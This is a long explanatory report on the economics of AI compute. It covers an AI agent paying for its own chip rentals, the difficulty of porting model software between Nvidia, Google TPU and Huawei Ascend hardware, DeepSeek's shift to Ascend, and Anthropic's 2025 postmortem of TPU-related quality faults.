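The same arithmetic applies on a small scale to an AI agent that earns its own compute. Suppose an agent does software work for paying clients and rents eight Blackwell chips at Ornn's April spot price of $4.08 an hour. A year of rent comes to

8 chips × 8,760 hours × $4.08 ≈ $286,000

or about $783 a day. Let v be what each chip-hour earns after all other costs, and r the rent for that hour. If the agent spends all its income on rent for the next billing period, then

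next period's chips = this period's chips × v/r

With monthly billing, an agent that starts with eight chips has 25 after a year if the ratio is 1.1, about 1,040 if it is 1.5, and about two if it is 0.9.

This growth depends on the rent staying where it is. An agent earning $4.12 per chip-hour in February, when Ornn's price was $2.75, could have grown 50% a month. At April's price, the same agent, doing equally good work, would have grown 1% a month. Anyone else who can earn $4.12 from a chip-hour also has a reason to bid up the rent until little profit is left.

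The model also assumes that the agent can always find more chips. At a ratio of 1.5, it would need about 91 in the seventh month, and in early 2026 half the providers SemiAnalysis asked couldn't supply even 64. A longer contract could secure them, but it takes much more cash up front. An extra Blackwell costs about $3,000 for a month at the April spot price, while an H100 on a three-year contract at $2.35 an hour, with 30% due up front, requires an initial payment of about $18,500. Somebody would also have to sign the contract for the agent, and possibly guarantee it.

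Slow-paying clients also limit growth. If they take three months to pay, the ratio of 1.5 applies only four times a year, and eight chips become about 40 instead of 1,040. Even for this slower growth, the agent needs savings to cover the rent while it waits to be paid.

Finally, v falls if the agent runs out of well-paid work. It would take the best-paid jobs first, and it would compete with many other agents. Epoch AI's *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (2026) estimates that those chips could run between 33 million and 171 million agents on frontier models at once.

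The proper test of the model would be to measure what autonomous agents earn per chip-hour. Company accounts are a rough substitute. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which would put the ratio at about 2. But that revenue also depends on thousands of employees, whose pay isn't included in compute spending. Anthropic had also bought the compute 12 to 18 months earlier, before demand surged. An agent starting now would pay current rents and have no established customers, so its ratio would probably be much lower.

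SpaceX has a ratio below 1. It built huge data centers for its own AI models, but Musk has privately acknowledged that renting the chips to rivals makes more money. An agent with such a ratio would also earn more by subletting its chips than by using them.

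## Why does software written for one chip run badly on another?

A developer who can't get or afford enough Nvidia chips may be able to use another company's. Google's seventh-generation TPU has about the same 16-bit arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as Nvidia's B200 and may cost less to own and run, according to PyTorch's *Helion on TPU*. But the developer gets that speed only if the software suits the chip. In Sail Research's *Chasing Speed of Light on TPU v6e*, engineers served Google's Gemma 4 31B model on an older TPU and at first reached 32% of the chip's rated arithmetic speed. Tuning the software raised this to 63%, which cut the chip time per token by about half.

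### One matrix multiplication, layer by layer

Language models do most of their arithmetic in matrix multiplications. Multiplying a small table of data, with 16 rows and 64 columns, by a 64-by-64 table of weights takes 16 × 64 × 64 = 65,536 multiplications, and almost as many additions, on any chip. Toulme's *From JAX to VLIW* traces a short program that begins with this multiplication down to the instructions a TPU runs.

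The top layer is the model code, which specifies the multiplication in one line without naming a chip. The next layer down is the framework, a library such as PyTorch or JAX that supplies ready-made operations and sends each one to whatever chip the programmer has selected. To do this, it needs a backend, which is the code that connects it to one type of chip.

The framework sends the program to a compiler, which turns it into instructions. Google's compiler, XLA, made 71 passes over Toulme's program. One replaced a division by 64 with a multiplication by 1/64, which is faster on most chips. Other passes made sense only on a TPU. XLA arranged the numbers in tiles of 8 rows by 128 columns to match the TPU's vector unit, and it copied a matrix into on-chip memory while the chip was still working on an earlier step. It also merged about 25 operations into five kernels.

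A kernel sets out how the chip loads the numbers, multiplies them and stores the result. Programmers can write kernels by hand, in CUDA for Nvidia's chips or in Pallas for TPUs. *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, presents matrix multiplication kernels that match or beat Nvidia's own library on the B200. But a kernel that is fast on one chip may be slow on a later chip from the same family. *A Debugging Journey into XLA, TPUs, and JAX*, by jeffcarp, describes a hand-written kernel that beat the ordinary JAX version on a third-generation TPU but was much slower than it on a fifth-generation one.

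If the matrix spans several chips, a communication library combines their partial results. Nvidia connects the chips in a rack through switches, so each can reach any other directly. Google connects each TPU to its neighbors in a grid whose edges wrap around. The best way to split the matrix and route the messages can therefore differ between the two systems.

| Layer | What carries over to a new chip | What has to change |
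|---|---|---|
| Model code | Almost all of it | Any sizes chosen to suit the old chip |
| Framework | The operations programmers call | The backend |
| Compiler | General simplifications | Tiling, memory planning and scheduling |
| Kernels | The mathematical method | Most of the code |
| Communication library | Requests such as "add up these partial results" | The way the messages travel |

### Causes of failure and slowness

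The simplest problem is a missing operation. Somebody has to write or generate a version of every framework operation for each chip, and some of these versions don't exist. A program that needs one either stops or runs the operation on the host computer's ordinary processor, which is slow because the data has to be sent there and back.

Matrix sizes that suit one chip can waste another's capacity. Model designers often give each attention head, a part of the model that compares tokens with each other, a width of 64. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) note in *TorchTPU* that current TPUs multiply most efficiently at widths of 128 or 256. A matrix with 64 columns fills only half of a 128-column tile. An engineer can't fix this by rewriting a kernel, because the width is part of the model's design, and changing it in a finished model means retraining.

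The amount of on-chip memory also matters. PyTorch's engineers tested two ways of running attention on a TPU. With 8,192 tokens, loading all the stored context into on-chip memory at the start gave 892 trillion FLOP/s, while loading it piece by piece gave 653 trillion. With 32,000 tokens, the faster method ran out of memory and only the slower one worked. A kernel designed around one chip's memory may likewise run out on a chip with less.

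Chips also differ in the number formats they support. FP16 and bfloat16 are both 16-bit formats, but FP16 keeps more digits and bfloat16 covers a wider range. The number 1.001 becomes about 1.00098 in FP16 and exactly 1 in bfloat16, while 70,000 becomes infinity in FP16 and 70,144 in bfloat16. Even with the same format, two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can round differently. An engineer who compares their outputs has to work out whether a small difference comes from rounding or a bug.

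Finally, the compiler may be immature. XLA prepares a program for inputs of a fixed size, so a new text length can force it to recompile, and Basile and colleagues were still working to reduce this delay in April 2026. PyTorch/XLA, the older route from PyTorch to TPUs, also required every chip to run identical code, although PyTorch programs often give one process extra work such as logging. Modular (2025), a company that sells software for running AI on different chips, argues that chip makers underfund this work because they see the chip as the product and the software as a cost. The argument serves Modular's business, but it would explain why a chip with good specifications can have poor software for years.

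### Moving data in CUDA and AscendC

In CUDA, a programmer writes what one thread does, and the GPU runs thousands of threads at once. Each thread can read a number directly from the chip's main memory, and the hardware automatically keeps recently used data in caches near the arithmetic units. A simple kernel can therefore give correct answers without specifying where to keep data, although programmers manage on-chip memory by hand in the fastest kernels.

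AscendC, Huawei's language for writing Ascend kernels, leaves much more of this to the programmer. To multiply two matrices, the programmer cuts them into pieces that fit the on-chip buffers, copies each piece from main memory, and rearranges the numbers into the small blocks that the matrix unit works on. The programmer then starts the multiplication and copies the result back. Separate units do the copying and arithmetic at the same time, so the programmer also has to specify which steps must wait for which. If a wait is missing, the matrix unit may start before its data has arrived and give a wrong answer. Huawei supplies ready-made routines for common cases, but programmers may have to do all of this work themselves for a new or unusual operation.

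TPU kernels must also copy data explicitly. PyTorch describes a TPU as having a few large workers, while a GPU has many small ones. A fast TPU kernel loads the next tile while the chip is still computing on the current one.

A CUDA kernel that relies on caches contains none of these copy and wait instructions, so an engineer can't port it line by line and has to work out which data each step needs, then write a new schedule. But a good schedule can keep the arithmetic units busy almost all the time. PyTorch's attention kernel for the newest TPU reached about 79% of the rated speed of the core it ran on.

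### The first large measurement

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how well AI frameworks move between chips, and knew of no earlier attempt to do so. They sampled 63 functions from PyTorch, 65 from TensorFlow (an older Google framework) and 63 from JAX. For each framework, they aimed to include the 20 functions used most often in a large collection of public code, plus a random selection from every level of popularity. They adapted the frameworks' own tests and ran them mainly on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU.

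| Framework | Failed at least some tests on the GPU | Failed at least some tests on the TPU | Slower on the TPU than on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

On the TPU, 27% of PyTorch's key functions failed only some of their tests and 17% failed completely. The study's headline finding, that a framework can lose more than 40% of its key functions on other hardware, combines these two groups, so "lose" is a bit strong. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones. Among PyTorch's 20 most used, 46% failed at least some tests.

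Missing kernels were the most common cause of failure in all three frameworks. Problems with number types caused more than 30% of PyTorch's failures. On the TPU, for example, a PyTorch number labeled 64-bit was actually 32-bit. About a fifth of the TPU failures in PyTorch and TensorFlow came from the lower precision of bfloat16, which made results differ from the expected values by more than the tests allowed.

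Mince and colleagues could time 43 PyTorch functions on both chips, and 35 of them (81.4%) were more than ten times slower on the TPU. The worst, a sorting function, slowed from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds. In JAX, 56 of 61 functions (91.8%) were faster on the TPU. Google's engineers designed JAX around XLA, while PyTorch's support for XLA came later in a separate library. JAX's results suggest that PyTorch's failures on the TPU came mostly from its software rather than the chip.

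The slowdowns are probably larger than a developer would see in practice. Each test was short, so compiling the program and sending data to the TPU contributed heavily to the measured time, while a long training run spreads that time over many steps. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that their short tests differ from real training. The failure rates are more reliable, and they hardly changed when a newer Nvidia GPU, the A100, replaced the T4.

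### PyTorch on other chips since 2023

The PyTorch figures are now out of date. In October 2026 Google released TorchTPU as open source. Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, describes it as a native PyTorch backend for TPUs that Google developed with Meta. It replaces PyTorch/XLA. Basile and colleagues aimed to let a developer move an existing program by changing only the line that selects the chip. TorchTPU can run operations one at a time, as PyTorch programmers expect, or merge them as the program runs, and merging usually makes the program at least 50% faster.

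Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026) reports that Meta already uses TorchTPU for some important production work. In Google's tests, training the model Qwen 3 8B reached up to 52% of the chips' rated speed, well above the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for the main stage of training. But this was Google's best result, on a fairly small model, and a frontier model would be a harder test. Amazon released TorchNeuron, a similar tool for its Trainium chips, a day before TorchTPU came out, according to UA.News' *Google open-sources TorchTPU to run PyTorch on its AI chips*.

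Getting a PyTorch program to run on a TPU is now much easier, but getting it to run fast can still take work. In PyTorch's tests, one attention operation took 88 milliseconds when XLA compiled ordinary PyTorch code and 20 milliseconds with a specially generated kernel. Plain matrix multiplication took about the same time either way. Toulme argues that the TPU compiler gets closer to the chip's best speed without hand-tuning than GPU compilers do. The matrix multiplication result fits that view, but the attention result does not, and attention takes up a large part of a language model's running time. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* notes that kernels under TorchTPU remain specific to TPUs.

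### Shared kernel languages

Engineers can avoid writing a separate kernel for every chip by using a shared kernel language. The best known is Triton, in which the programmer describes operations on blocks of data and the compiler divides the work among threads (Modular, 2025). TileLang and PyTorch's Helion take a similar approach with tiles.

*The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) describes an attention kernel written entirely in Triton that reached state-of-the-art speed on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. This is especially useful for AMD, because kernels converted from CUDA don't always run well on its GPUs. The conversion is often easy, since AMD's HIP language closely resembles CUDA. But Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's data center GPUs run them in groups of 64, so a converted kernel that relies on the smaller group size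 can be slow or give wrong answers.

Shared source code isn't enough, because the best tile sizes and other settings still depend on the chip. *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning* (Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica, 2025) therefore recommends a program that tries many settings on the actual chip and keeps the fastest. Helion works this way. Red Hat's *From hand-tuned to generated* (2026) found that its tuning can take more than 15 minutes for each kernel and input size. At that rate, tuning 20 kernels with ten input sizes each would take more than 50 hours for every new type of chip. This is machine time, though, which costs far less than an expert's time.

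A shared programming language helps less on a chip whose own compiler is already good. Across 16 kernels on a TPU, the versions written in Helion, a shared language, were on average 12% faster than those from XLA, the TPU's own compiler. Nearly all of that gain came from the attention kernel. The other 15 were only about 2% faster on average, and seven of the 16 were slower.

### The hardware lottery

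When some operations run better than others on the available chips, researchers have a reason to prefer ideas that use those operations. Hooker (2020) named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks took about three decades to gain wide acceptance. Ordinary processors handled instructions one after another and spent much of their time waiting for memory, so they were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications that neural networks require. Nvidia and others built GPUs for video games, and in the 2000s researchers found that GPUs could also train neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor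 cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited systems based on logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

Specialized chips may make this problem worse. Hooker cites Paul Barham and Michael Isard's work on capsule networks, which were designed to help image-recognition systems handle rotated objects. These networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are optimized for matrix multiplication. Chip companies have little reason to support such an idea early because, by Hooker's figures, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million, took two to three years to develop, and paid off only if it was used for more than three years.

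Hooker admits the argument's weakness, which is that nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks might have failed on any hardware. The neural network example is stronger, because the same basic idea did badly on one kind of hardware and well on another. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the lottery can also speed up progress, since researchers who all work on ideas that suit today's chips can build on each other's results. The risk is that they neglect something better. The paper's suggested example is text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token.

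A finished AI system keeps the design choices that suited its original chip when it moves to another. The 64-wide attention heads are one example, and van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026) list others, including the storage order of an image's color channels and the use of operations whose output size depends on the data. Familiar designs also take less work to move. When Google prepared its newest TPUs to run Qwen 3.5, its engineers reused tuned kernels for the standard parts and wrote new ones only for what was new in the model, such as an unusual form of attention. A model with more new parts would have taken more work, which gives designers another reason to use common designs.

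Hooker's recommended remedies included specialized programming languages, automatic tuning, and public funding for unusual hardware. Triton and Helion do what Hooker hoped such languages would, but mostly for operations that today's language models already use.

### Do the fastest kernels need to be portable?

Some kernel programmers think the fastest code will always be specific to one chip, and that this is fine. Sul and Ré (2026), in *Retire the Abstractions*, come close to this view. They belong to the group behind ThunderKittens, which gives programmers reusable building blocks for CUDA kernels. In 2025 they used building blocks like these to write a megakernel, which combines many of a model's operations into one very large kernel. In 2026 they wrote another megakernel without such building blocks, using AI agents to help write code for one specific chip.

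Sul and Ré concluded that a kernel's code is disposable, but that the ideas behind it and the tests that check new versions are worth keeping. If programmers can easily write a new kernel for each chip, there is little reason to sacrifice speed for portability. The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that teams sharing the same building blocks all help find the bugs in them, whereas teams writing their own kernels each have a separate set of bugs. Sul and Ré add that they know this field unusually well, so their experience may not apply to other programmers.

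Modular prefers to keep one kernel and replace only the parts that depend on the chip. Its kernel has the same overall structure across chips, but the step that loads data uses special copying hardware on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and groups of cooperating threads on AMD's. Modular sells tools for this, so it has a commercial interest in the approach. Both sides accept that the code closest to the chip has to be specific to it.

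Sul and Ré's approach works only if developers can reliably check each new kernel. A developer moving an existing model can usually do this by comparing the new chip's output with the old chip's. But the two outputs won't match to the last digit, so somebody still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

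## What happens when a leading model has to move to different chips?

The Chinese company DeepSeek is moving its models to Huawei's Ascend chips because US export controls limit its access to Nvidia's. Its models were slow on Ascend and reportedly failed to train there at first. Anthropic chooses to run Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Claude kept running on all three but sometimes produced bad output.

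### US export controls

The US has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by making weaker versions for Chinese customers, such as the H800, and a year later the US restricted those too. Policymakers have since argued over whether to allow exports of newer chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which favors keeping the controls, estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

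Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a license for advanced AI chips that go into data centers supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies.

### DeepSeek's first attempts

In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with a team of Huawei engineers at its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The sources said the failure was the main reason DeepSeek missed a launch planned for May 2025.

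DeepSeek released a preview of its next major version, V4, in April 2026, eleven months after that planned launch. It released several smaller updates in between, so the failed training probably delayed the company by much less than eleven months.

Inference on Ascend already looked practical. DeepSeek's research suggested that Huawei's older Ascend 910C delivers 60% of the Nvidia H100's inference performance (Tom's Hardware, *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*). In September 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp with support from the first day for Ascend and CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA (Tom's Hardware, *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN*, 2025).

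First-day support means that the model runs, but often without everything the Nvidia version offers. Many companies serve models with an open-source program called vLLM, whose Ascend version is separate code that replaces large parts of the original. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of serving models on Ascend, found that this version has only some of the Nvidia version's features, and that which features work depends on the release.

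### The V4 models

V4 comes in two sizes: V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the smaller V4-Flash. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and leave most of their parameters unused for that token.

DeepSeek said it had optimized V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei said that its Ascend 950 systems fully supported V4 and that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. The analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei didn't specify which stage of training. It could have been fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than pretraining. No public evidence establishes that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Ascend chips.

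DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software for mixture-of-experts models that the company tested on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. In these models, a chip has to send each token's data to whichever chip holds the right expert and then collect the result. The software divides the experts into small groups so that, while a chip computes one group, it can receive the data for the next and send back the results of the previous one. This made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong version without the overlap. At that point, DeepSeek had published only the CUDA version, which runs on Nvidia chips.

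The paper also calculates how fast the links between chips must be for this method. For V4-Pro, the exchange can happen during the arithmetic without adding time if the chip does no more than 6,144 FLOP for each byte its links can carry. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about 1,034 trillion FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, so its links need to carry only about 170 GB a second. They can carry up to 2,000 GB a second in both directions combined, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Slower arithmetic requires less link bandwidth, which makes this kind of model a good fit for Huawei's hardware.

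The first versions of the software were still very slow. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked V4's inference speed on Huawei, Nvidia and AMD chips and reported a hundredfold improvement in 26 days. The gain was that large mostly because the starting speed was so low.

### Why inference moved before training

Cunningham estimated how many Ascend chips it takes to match one Nvidia GB300. The figures for inference and training are modeled, not measured.

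| What is compared | Ascend 950DT chips per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Arithmetic speed | About 5 |
| Inference output | About 3 |
| Output in frontier training | 8 to 10 |

Huawei's chips are closest to Nvidia's in memory bandwidth, which matters most for writing tokens, and furthest behind in arithmetic, which matters most for training. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham finds that four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, but if the ratio for training is eight or ten to one, the same chips would do the training work of only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

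Training also requires all the chips to stay synchronized. In pretraining, every chip waits for the others at every step, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands. For serving users, 16,000 Ascend 910Cs could be split into about 42 independent groups of 384 chips, and a failure in one group would leave the others working.

Number formats were another obstacle. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit format for decimal numbers that the 910C doesn't support. DeepSeek could convert the finished weights to 8-bit whole numbers for inference, but training needs FP8 or a higher-precision format that uses more computing resources. The Ascend 950 series supports FP8.

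Post-training falls between inference and pretraining. In reinforcement learning, generating answers, which is inference, takes most of the time. Updating the model's parameters takes less time but has the same communication demands as pretraining.

### Post-training on the Ascend 910C

In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team had completed post-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The team included Huawei and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute but apparently not DeepSeek, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The team updated all of the model's parameters, whereas methods that need less computation change only a small fraction of them.

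The institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that the chips reached 11.67% of their peak speed with the open-source training recipe. Communication took more than half of the time, and much of the rest went to parts of V4 that differ from older models. The kernel that computes the gradients for V4's unusual form of attention took 17% of the computing time. The chip's arithmetic units were idle for more than 90% of that time while it moved data and calculated memory addresses. By contrast, ordinary matrix multiplications kept the chip's matrix unit about 85% to 95% busy.

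Other parts of V4 ran as long chains of tiny operations. A single training step launched more than 206,000 kernels, and 58% of them finished in under 20 microseconds. Each one still had to load its inputs from main memory and write its results back.

The engineers first changed how they split the model across chips to reduce exchanges in the attention layers. They then merged chains of small operations into single kernels that keep intermediate results on the chip, which made one step 8.9 times as fast. An AI agent tuned some of the slowest kernels. Together these changes raised utilization to 34.22%, near the top of Denain and Wu's 15% to 35% range.

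Some of the slow code was written in Triton, the shared kernel language. One Triton kernel gave correct results on Ascend but split its work into 4,096 blocks. A version in Huawei's own language, AscendC, used 48 blocks and ran about 7.5 times as fast. Portable code can therefore give developers a starting point on an unfamiliar chip, but they may still need to replace it later.

*SLAI T-Rex* doesn't show whether Ascend can handle a frontier pretraining run. Its stability test ran the smaller V4-Flash on 128 chips for 800 steps without a failure, but a pretraining run would have to keep tens of thousands of chips synchronized for weeks.

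### Ascend libraries and V4.1 Flash

On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released three tools for Ascend, developed with Huawei's support. DeepGEMM-Ascend does matrix multiplications, and DeepEP-Ascend handles the traffic between experts. Both have the same programming interface as DeepSeek's Nvidia libraries, so developers can keep most of the code that calls them. The third adds native Ascend 950 support to TileLang, a shared kernel language. According to Tom's Hardware, TileLang's compiler now works out the scheduling and the waits between steps, which AscendC programmers otherwise write by hand.

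DeepSeek also launched V4.1 Flash in September, with 552 billion parameters. The company says it cut the memory the model needs for each stored token from 3,514 bytes to 890, according to NDTV Profit's *IPO-Bound DeepSeek Launches V4.1-Flash As Smallest Model In New AI Architecture*. At that size, a context of 98,000 tokens takes about 87 MB, compared with 3.4 GB for Kimi K2.6, which needs 35 kilobytes per token. The saving matters most when a developer has to work with less memory bandwidth.

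On December 1, DeepSeek published its Ascend inference code and figures from live service. With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, half of all answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each user received 138 tokens a second. Each chip brought in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *国产算力换挡提速*. These are DeepSeek's own numbers, and the revenue per chip depends on what the company charges.

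TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, compared the Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB200. Recent software raised the Ascend chip's output from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second, a 2.75-fold increase. It now generates text at about 30% of the GB200's speed, with half the memory bandwidth. It processes prompts at about a third of the GB200's speed, although by TecnoAndroid's figures it has 17% of the arithmetic speed. These ratios are rough, because the GB200 was either running well below its limit or slowed by something other than arithmetic.

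Other companies can't reproduce DeepSeek's results with the public code alone, because it lacks parts of the full service. They would have to add their own context storage and load balancing, plus a system that runs reading prompts and writing responses separately, according to *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

These results came out about seven months after the V4 preview and fourteen months after the first model with first-day Ascend support, and Huawei helped throughout.

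### The plan to train V5 on Ascend

DeepSeek plans to train its next-generation model, V5, mainly on Ascend 950 chips in 2027, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the report to STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet that cited industry sources. The report is consistent with Liang reportedly telling investors that training on Chinese chips was one of the company's biggest strategic bets and had to succeed. Huawei should deliver the chips between late 2026 and early 2027, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026).

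Estimates of how many chips this would take differ. Chinese media cited by The Standard estimate that training a model with two trillion parameters would take 15,000 Nvidia B200s or 30,000 Ascend 950s. That assumes two Ascend chips can do the training work of one B200. Cunningham puts the ratio at eight to ten, though for the slightly newer GB300. At that ratio, the same job would need more than 100,000 Ascend chips.

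There is some evidence that pretraining on Chinese chips can work. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators without having to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible, but Meituan hasn't published the run's length or utilization. Cunningham estimates that the run used about 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute, and LongCat performs below the leading models.

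Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable." DeepSeek's libraries will probably help, but mainly with models that resemble DeepSeek's.

### Poor software or too few chips?

DeepSeek faces shortages of both good software and chips, and the two can be measured separately. Software tuning let the Shenzhen team get 2.9 times as much from the same 910C chips and let DeepSeek generate text 2.75 times as fast on the 950DT. After tuning, V4-Pro's utilization on Ascend was about as good as developers usually get on Nvidia chips, at least at that scale.

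The shortage of chips is much larger. Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the 1.1 million at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Even if Horinger's chips could run at 100% of their peak speed, they would deliver only about a fifth of what Colossus 2 delivers at 34% of its peak. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about 4% of the 3.7 million that Meta's Hyperion, the largest site, should have by then.

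High-bandwidth memory is the main reason Huawei produces less compute than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use and gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte, which puts Nvidia's total output at around 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times as Chinese factories make more, but Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte should grow to nine times, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its own supply that year, enough to match Nvidia's memory, it would produce only about 11% as much compute.

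Better software can't make up for a gap of that size, though it affects how well a company uses the chips it gets. Developers can also still buy or rent some Nvidia hardware. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses its rented Nvidia chips entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by *The Business Times*. If each release takes a fixed amount of compute, that means losing about half of Moonshot's compute. Moonshot might still be able to train its models, but each would come out later, when competing models had improved.

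### Anthropic's three platforms

Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all three. It fell short of that in August and September 2025, and *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains what went wrong.

The first fault was a routing error unrelated to the type of chip. From August 5, Anthropic's system sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a future version with a million-token context, and those servers gave worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Later messages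 in a conversation usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad answers in a row.

The second fault affected only TPUs. On August 25 Anthropic changed a setting on its TPU servers to make them faster. The change occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code had obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

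The third fault, also on TPUs, came from a bug in Google's XLA compiler. Before Claude picks its next token, it discards the unlikely ones. Claude calculates probabilities in 16-bit bfloat16, but XLA had converted some of the operations to 32-bit because those run faster on that part of the chip. As a result, two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most likely. Suppose one part records the highest probability as 0.3345 in 32-bit, and another looks for tokens that are at least that probable. In bfloat16, the same probability is 0.3340, so the most likely token is discarded.

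Anthropic noticed a version of this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The removal exposed a second bug, in which a fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for some batch sizes and model settings. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, suspected it in two larger models, and switched to an exact method that is slightly slower.

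### Why the faults were hard to find

The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The code gave the right answer when the engineers ran it on an ordinary processor.

Anthropic's quality tests also missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Because the three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, users' complaints didn't point to any one cause. The first complaints came in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until the end of the month. It finished rolling out the last routing fix on September 18, more than six weeks after the fault began.

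Comparing the TPUs' output with another chip's would have caught the Thai characters if the test had included a prompt that triggered them. But most such comparisons would have missed the compiler bug, because it appeared only at certain batch sizes. Anthropic's remedy was to build tests that better distinguish a working version from a broken one, and to run them continuously on the servers that handle customers' requests.

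### Is running on three kinds of chip worth it?

Anthropic says it uses several platforms to get enough capacity and to serve users around the world. Using several platforms has become more useful since 2025, because the company ran short of compute in 2026 even with large deals for all three kinds of chip. If Claude had run only on Nvidia chips, Anthropic would have had to compete for all of Claude's capacity in the part of the market where supply was tightest.

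Being able to switch suppliers should also help Anthropic get better prices, but there is less evidence for this. Because of its minimum payments to Google and Amazon, it can't credibly threaten to leave either soon. Its bargaining power is probably greatest when it places new orders.

When a model runs on several platforms, each one needs its own optimizations, and engineers have to test every infrastructure change on every platform and server configuration. With three platforms and two server types, for example, each change needs six sets of tests. Two of the three faults in 2025 could happen only on TPUs, and one of them came from a compiler that Anthropic didn't write and couldn't fix alone.

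The extra chip supply is almost certainly worth the trouble for Anthropic. The two TPU faults lasted days or weeks and affected only some answers, while losing a platform would cut off a large share of its customers. A small developer would need similar engineering work to support a second kind of chip but would gain far less compute.

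## Can AI systems do the porting themselves?

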